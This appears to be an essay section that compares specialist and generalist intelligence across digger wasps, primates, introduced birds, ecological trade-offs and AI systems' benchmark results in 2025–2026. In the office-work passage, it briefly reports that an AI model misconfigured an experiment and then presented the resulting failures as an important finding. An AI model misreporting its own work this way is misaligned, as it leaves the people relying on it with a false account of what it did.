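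In the largest test Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved each of 31 wasps' prey to 15 positions up to eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times and ten broke out of the routine. Five gave up looking for their prey, and the other four did not finish for various reasons. So many wasps are rigid in this situation, but the species as a whole is not.

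The routine is also less foolish than it looks. Some wasps use the trip into the burrow to turn round, so that they can pull the prey in after them. Brockmann thought that the wasps she studied repeated the routine because prey pulled in the wrong way can easily get stuck. On sandy slopes, prey often slides away even when no experimenter moves it. Teschner watched one wasp lose her caterpillar six times on such a slope. On the seventh attempt, the wasp held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

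Baerends found more impressive flexibility in the way his wasps fed their young. A wasp looks after several nests at once and visits each one to check it before she brings more caterpillars. Baerends replaced the burrows with plaster ones that he could open, and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp adjusted how much food she brought according to what she had found, sometimes as late as the following day.

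This weakens Newman's use of the wasp. Her failure to deal with a moved cricket is poor evidence that she is equally mechanical in everything else. But adapting well when she stocks a nest doesn't make her a generalist, and nothing in Keijzer's account suggests that she could adapt to a different job.

### General intelligence in animals

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence that animals other than humans have general intelligence. In most of the studies, researchers looked for a factor like the *g* that psychologists find in people. Burkart and colleagues use *g* for a factor that explains differences between members of one species, and *G* for one that explains differences between species. They also use the digger wasp as an example of inflexibility, without mentioning the wasps that broke the routine.

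| Animals | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, in many studies | Up to eight tasks, such as finding the way through a maze or telling smells apart | *g* usually explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 tasks | No single *g* |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 tasks, mostly the same ones | A *g* factor, which was partly heritable |
| 24 groups of primates | Nine kinds of laboratory test | Strong evidence for *G*, which was related to brain size |
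| 99 primates from seven species | 17 tasks | No evidence for *g* or *G* |

The evidence from mice is the most convincing, because researchers have also tested what *g* predicts. Mice with higher *g* did better on separate tests of reasoning, and training mice's working memory raised their *g*. The primate studies often used few animals, and the two chimpanzee studies reached opposite conclusions partly because the researchers analysed the results differently.

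*g* doesn't measure breadth in animals any more than it does in people. *G* comes closer because it shows whether some species do better than others on many different tasks, but the result depends on which tasks researchers include. Some birds that store food have an excellent memory for places without being unusually clever in other ways, and tests that left out such talents would make specialists look worse than they are.

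The journal published 28 commentaries with *The evolution of general intelligence*. One is titled "An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence". Good health, for instance, could improve an animal's performance on every test even if each test used a separate ability. In another commentary, the philosophers Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina object that Burkart and colleagues use "domain-general" for several things, including learning, reasoning and the capacity to develop differently in different surroundings. These don't always occur together. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexible behaviour varies independently of innovation, problem-solving and brain size.

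Burkart and colleagues find it puzzling that general intelligence evolved, because it seems to require a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and it doesn't help an animal until the animal has learned something useful. They suggest that social learning solves much of this problem. A young ape watches what its mother eats and how she gets it, so it applies its intelligence to skills that have already kept an adult alive. Buskell and Halina point out that octopuses are a possible counterexample, because they are good at solving problems but often meet each other only to mate.

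If this explanation is right for apes, a young ape isn't quite an ultimate agent, because its mother helps choose its problems while it learns, though it has to manage without her later. General learning can also produce adults who look like specialists. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities readily see a stick as a tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. After enough practice, a learned skill becomes as fast and automatic as an innate one, so an observer can't tell from the skill alone whether a specialised mechanism or a general one produced it.

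### Birds in new places

Releasing a species somewhere it has never lived tests how well it handles unfamiliar problems. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Daniel Sol and colleagues, 2005) compared the outcomes of more than 600 bird introductions. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. The advantage seemed to come from innovation, which the researchers measured by counting published reports of new feeding behaviour. House sparrows, for example, have learned to open the doors of a bus station by setting off the automatic sensors.

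Several later studies support the connection. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found the same pattern in introduced amphibians and reptiles in all seven of the world's biogeographic regions except Australasia. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* (2011) linked large brains to success in moving into cities. It also found that species did better if their members varied more in their fear of people, so a species may cope with change partly because some of its members already suit the new conditions. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* compared 220 species and found that adults of larger-brained species also survive better in their usual habitats.

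Other results go against it. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, a 2023 study of parrots in the United States, found no evidence that species with larger brains were more likely to establish breeding populations. The only factor that mattered in its simple model was how long ago each species first arrived. But parrots all have fairly large brains, so a comparison among them may miss a difference that is clear across birds in general.

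*Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (2018) found that birds on remote islands have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but that the increase mostly evolved after they arrived. Large-brained families were no more likely to have species on islands, and successful colonists include small-brained pigeons and rails. This doesn't directly contradict the research on introduced birds, because birds that people release don't have to cross an ocean.

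Among birds as a whole, large brains are associated with variable environments. The biologists Carlos Botero and Trevor Fristoe found that species that already had big brains were more likely to move into such places, as Birding Wire reported, so the association doesn't show that variable environments produced the brains. The same caution applies to Chiappe and MacDonald, who support their theory by pointing out that human brains grew most when the climate was least stable. The timing fits their theory, but it can't show by itself that the climate caused the growth.

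None of these studies measures breadth directly. A large brain is only a rough sign of flexibility, and a species can be flexible in a narrow range of tasks, as the wasps are. Studies of how many habitats and foods a species uses come closer. Sarah Overington and colleagues, in *Are innovative species ecological generalists?* (2011), found that North American birds that live in more kinds of habitat innovate more, but that birds with broader diets do not. Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues, in *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size* (2009), separated new techniques from new foods and found that techniques account for the link between innovation and brain size. Eating many things therefore doesn't seem to require much cleverness, since a gull can do it by swallowing whatever it finds.

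### When does specialising pay?

Cosmides and Tooby's argument that a jack of all trades is master of none also applies to species. Ecologists speak of a *trade-off* when a feature that helps an animal in one setting hinders it in another. A beak that is ideal for cracking large seeds, for example, is poorly suited to catching insects. Whether the specialist or the generalist does better depends on how the environment varies.

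Suppose one plant grows best in wet years, while another grows moderately well in any year. The table shows how much each population multiplies in a year.

| Plant | Wet year | Dry year | Average of the two | Growth per year if they alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | × 2 | × 0.4 | 1.2 | √(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.89 |
| Generalist | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The specialist has the higher average yearly growth but dies out, because yearly growth rates multiply and a bad year more than cancels a good one. After 20 years of alternating weather, 100 specialists become about 11, and 100 generalists about 670. The specialist grows faster in the long run only if more than about 63 per cent of years are wet.

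The result changes if the variation is in space rather than time. Suppose half the land is always wet, the other half is always dry, and each half has its own specialist, which doubles every year. The generalist loses in both places. A varied world can therefore be full of narrow species, provided that each usually ends up in the right part of it. The generalist gets its advantage from variation that an organism can't escape, such as a change in the weather. The advantage also depends on how much the generalist gives up by being general, which may be very little if one skill is useful for many tasks.

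A species whose members have a narrow range of abilities can also survive by producing many offspring. An oyster releases millions of eggs, and nearly all the young die, but only a few need to survive to replace the parents. If conditions change slowly, the young that suit the new conditions are more likely to survive, so the species adapts without any individual oyster learning anything.

Specialised organisms therefore limit the practical claim but don't refute it. A koala in a eucalyptus forest gets by with a narrow range of skills because its *niche*, meaning the conditions it lives in and how it makes its living there, matches it with tasks it can do, as a user does for a tool. This match arose without anyone arranging it, because koalas' ancestors that suited the forest left more descendants than those that didn't, for as long as the forest lasted.

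Specialisation is only as reliable as the niche. Many rails that settled on remote islands lost the ability to fly, which did them little harm where no mammals hunted them. Then people arrived with rats and cats, and many of these species died out. A person whose work changes can switch to a different tool, but a flightless bird can reach an island that still suits it only if conservationists move it there.

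## Have general AI systems overtaken specialised ones?

AI offers a quicker way than evolution to compare specialists with generalists. Engineers can fit a program to chess or protein folding in a few years, while natural selection took many generations to fit the koala to its forest.

The general systems are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train them on large amounts of text and on practice problems, then sell the same model for translation, programming and legal research. If specialising always improves performance, these models should do worse than purpose-built systems at the tasks those systems were built for. When a general model does better, a user gives up no performance by choosing it. Losing to a specialised system would not refute the practical claim, which concerns agents that face many kinds of problem.

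### Programming contests

OpenAI compared general and specialised systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). In a programming contest, competitors write short programs to solve puzzles, and a computer tests the programs. OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving a general model, o1, further training in programming. Its engineers also designed a contest strategy in which o1-ioi wrote thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted the most promising. A later general model, o3, had no hand-made strategy.

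| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Score at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1,673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi (extra training and a hand-made strategy) | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2,724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. o1-ioi reached that level only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem instead of the usual 50. Its hand-made strategy added about 400 points to its Codeforces rating, but o3, which had no such strategy, was rated 510 points higher than o1-ioi with it. o3 had learned on its own to write a slow, simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

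The comparison was uneven because o3 was newer and had more training. A hand-made strategy might have helped o3 too. But the result shows how quickly progress in general models can overtake the advantage that engineers build into a specialised one. o3's training included a great deal of programming, so contest problems were not new to it, and it was general only in the sense that it wasn't built just for contests.

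### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language first. In 2025 general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked from the problems in ordinary language and each scored 35, enough for gold. Google DeepMind had given its model extra material on mathematics, so that model was still somewhat specialised.

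By autumn 2026 general models were producing new research. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, includes a result about gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped to lower it to 186. The model also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

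AI systems helped solve more famous problems in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof itself is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes an AI-made proof about the theory behind particle physics, which also has a Lean version. Later that month, Anthropic posted a claimed proof, also in Lean, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Mathematicians had not yet checked it when Linford described it in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (2026).

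Human involvement in these results varied. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof himself, whereas Linford reports that credit for the VP ≠ VNP work went to a Claude model. Linford also reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) that Anthropic's new model produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

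Some of the work came from models that companies have not released, and outsiders can't easily tell how much extra mathematical training those had. That doubt doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra, which is on general sale. Customers use it for legal work, slides and web design, so it has kept its range while being skilled at mathematics. The Lean checker is purely a specialist. A general model can use it to check every step reliably, which is a great help that few other subjects offer.

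### Where specialists still lead

Goldfeder and colleagues chose protein folding as their main example of the benefits of specialising. General models are now catching up in the related task of designing new proteins. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, without using a specialised biological model.

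In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed for five targets attached to their target (10.9 per cent). The makers of RFdiffusion, a specialised program, reported 19 per cent for their own designs. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's proteins and selected which designs to test.

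The two groups used different sets of targets, and success depends heavily on the target. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, reports that 18 of the 35 successes came from one target and only one from another. RFdiffusion also dates from 2023. A newer specialised program, BindCraft, had a reported average success rate of about 46 per cent in 2025 on its own set of targets, so the specialists' lead may be larger than the first comparison suggests.

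On tests that need only a computer, the general models often did better.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (unreleased research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (GPT-6 series) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fit a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Design a small protein that attaches to a target in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2 with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |

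Some of these scores may reflect memorised answers, as oaoage notes. Only the unreleased model beat RFdiffusion on the first task, and GPT-6.2 came slightly below it. The general models are also still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for.

Chess engines have a much larger lead. In August 2025 o3 won a tournament for general language models, and Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual player. The best engines have ratings above 3,500. Weather forecasting also relies on specialised systems. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a purpose-built AI model into regular use, and reported that it was up to 20 per cent more accurate than the centre's physics simulation on some measures. The comparison did not include a language model, which would be poorly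 suited to turning millions of measurements into a map of the next day's pressure.

A general model with access to a computer doesn't need to play chess well, though, because it can run a chess engine. It then does the router's job, and the range of problems the combination can handle depends on how well the model recognises which tool each one needs. A chess engine, by contrast, can't call a language model when it is given a problem outside chess.

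Specialised systems can also remain useful because they are cheap. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. A company that sorts a million parcels a day has no reason to pay for a sorting machine that can also prove theorems. This is a good reason to build specialised systems, but only when the company knows what the task will be.

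### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

Beating a specialist at its own task shows little about how well a system handles tasks its makers didn't expect. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this ability. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

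GPT-6 Astra has come close to a perfect score on all three versions, with OpenAI reporting 98.5, 95.0 and 99.9 per cent. When the second version came out in March 2025, the leading models could solve only a few per cent of it. On the third, OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, said that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

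The jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent exaggerates the progress, because the older models played under less favourable conditions. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run. According to MindStudio, an AI software company, the new settings preserve the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The change still seems fair as a test of Astra, since a person playing the same game would also remember what she had tried a minute earlier.

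The result is strong evidence of adaptability in small, self-contained worlds. A system that learned to master only such worlds would still be a specialist, though an unusual one. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team warned against treating a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

The commercial game Slay the Spire is a longer and messier test. Players build a deck of cards and fight their way up a tower, and an early mistake can ruin a run hours later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. Astra won 98 per cent at that level but only 17 per cent at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85 per cent.

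The models had a good deal of information about this game, which is almost ten years old, so the researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. At the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, Astra won 35 per cent of runs and top players won about 95 per cent. Astra's skill therefore doesn't come only from what people have written about the original, but Astra is still far behind a person who has practised one game for years.

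### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new employee would, and got one attempt without human help.

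Epoch graded each piece of work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). They did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement.

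One failure came when Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. McCarthy complained that expert systems usually don't recognise their own limits, and his complaint also applies here, although Astra has far more knowledge than they had.

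Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November, and that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

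A model can average 82 per cent and still finish no tasks, because an employer needs every requirement met. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.82²⁰, or about 2 per cent. To meet all 20 half the time, it would need a chance of nearly 97 per cent on each. With modest further improvement, a model that has long fallen just short could therefore start finishing tasks quite suddenly.

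The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks Epoch included. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If a test drops tasks as models master them, models will keep failing it however much they improve. Epoch's results show the shrinking part of its work that models still can't do.

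### A gap between two kinds of task

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the pattern is general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between performance on *verifiable* tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They have begun to test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

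Newer models may already do better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes original academic research that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, got from Fable 5.2, and calls it interesting and useful. One observer's opinion is weaker evidence than a review panel's, but it concerns a newer model, from November 2026.

A likely reason for the gap is that models can practise some tasks far more than others. A computer can check a proof or test a program in seconds, so developers can let a model attempt millions of them and reward the successes. Nobody can judge a million research plans, and the important ones may take years to evaluate. If this is right, general models excel at verifiable tasks partly because those tasks suit their training. In that respect they resemble specialists, though their specialty is very broad and includes most of mathematics.

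### Is artificial general intelligence already here?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models are generally intelligent. They start from the premise, which Daily Nous quotes, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people clearly meet the standard and pocket calculators clearly don't. They also believe that critics often demand more of machines than of human beings.

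Much of their case consists of replies to objections. They argue that needing far more examples than a child does doesn't count against a language model's intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays no worse than one who took a single year. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. They say it doesn't require setting one's own goals either, since an Oracle of Delphi that gave correct answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

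Several philosophers objected in the discussion at Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that the definition refers to human tasks, some of which involve controlling a body, but that the authors later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. He argued that the radio alien might well be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent by their definition. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and he found the reply about the oracle too quick. Another commenter pointed out that a human professor can usually say where her knowledge ends, whereas nobody can predict where a language model will go wrong.

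The oracle is an example of intelligence without independence, so it doesn't support the practical claim. A caretaker who could consult one would still have to notice the water on the floor and decide whether to ask first about the water or her hand. Even if the *Nature* argument succeeds completely, it doesn't settle whether these systems could manage as ultimate agents.

More people have since accepted something like its conclusion. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. According to Mowshowitz, Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a system with a very wide range of abilities and surprising gaps.

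### Scoring one ability at a time

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the gaps in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, tested each with tasks like those psychologists use on people, and scored each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
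|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores no longer describe the best models, but the profile is still instructive. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it retained nothing from one conversation to the next. Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for the lack of another. Multiplying them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article mentions an intermediate method, which penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score from 57 per cent to about 24.

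The better method depends on what the score is for. Adding is reasonable for someone who wants a research assistant, because she can make up for its lack of memory by keeping records herself. But an agent working alone through a winter needs to remember which valve it closed yesterday, and skill at mathematics won't make up for forgetting. As a practical comparison, the same comment reports that GPT-5 produced acceptable work for only 1.7 per cent of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and the best agent then tested did so for 2.5 per cent.

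Developers have since found ways round the memory problem. OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a workaround, because the model itself learns nothing from the notes. The man with Alzheimer's disease in *Extended Intelligence* also uses notes, and he successfully finds his way around Manhattan with them.

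### Uneven performance and the mark of intelligence

A mind, or whatever these systems have, can evidently be excellent at some kinds of thinking and poor at others that people find easier. Descartes would have taken the gaps as proof that these systems don't reason at all. He thought reason works everywhere, so a machine that misreads its own failed experiment can't be using reason when it does mathematics. That conclusion is hard to accept now, because Astra's proof about primes 186 apart was new and Astra couldn't have looked it up. Failures at other tasks are a bad reason to dismiss a success like this.

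Breadth is still useful evidence, but it is easy to overestimate. General models are uneven even on tasks with clear answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, at its launch, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan and colleagues ranked its successor first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but still judged it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect the best models to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

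If every task comes with clear instructions and a way to mark the result, one ability, solving well-stated problems, might explain much of the success in all 11 fields. Those successes may therefore not be 11 separate pieces of evidence. Covering many subjects is different from handling many *kinds* of problem. An agent could know law, biology and chip design and still fail when nobody tells it which of them it needs. Epoch's office tasks test the ability to handle different kinds of problem better than most benchmarks do, but even there someone had written down the task.
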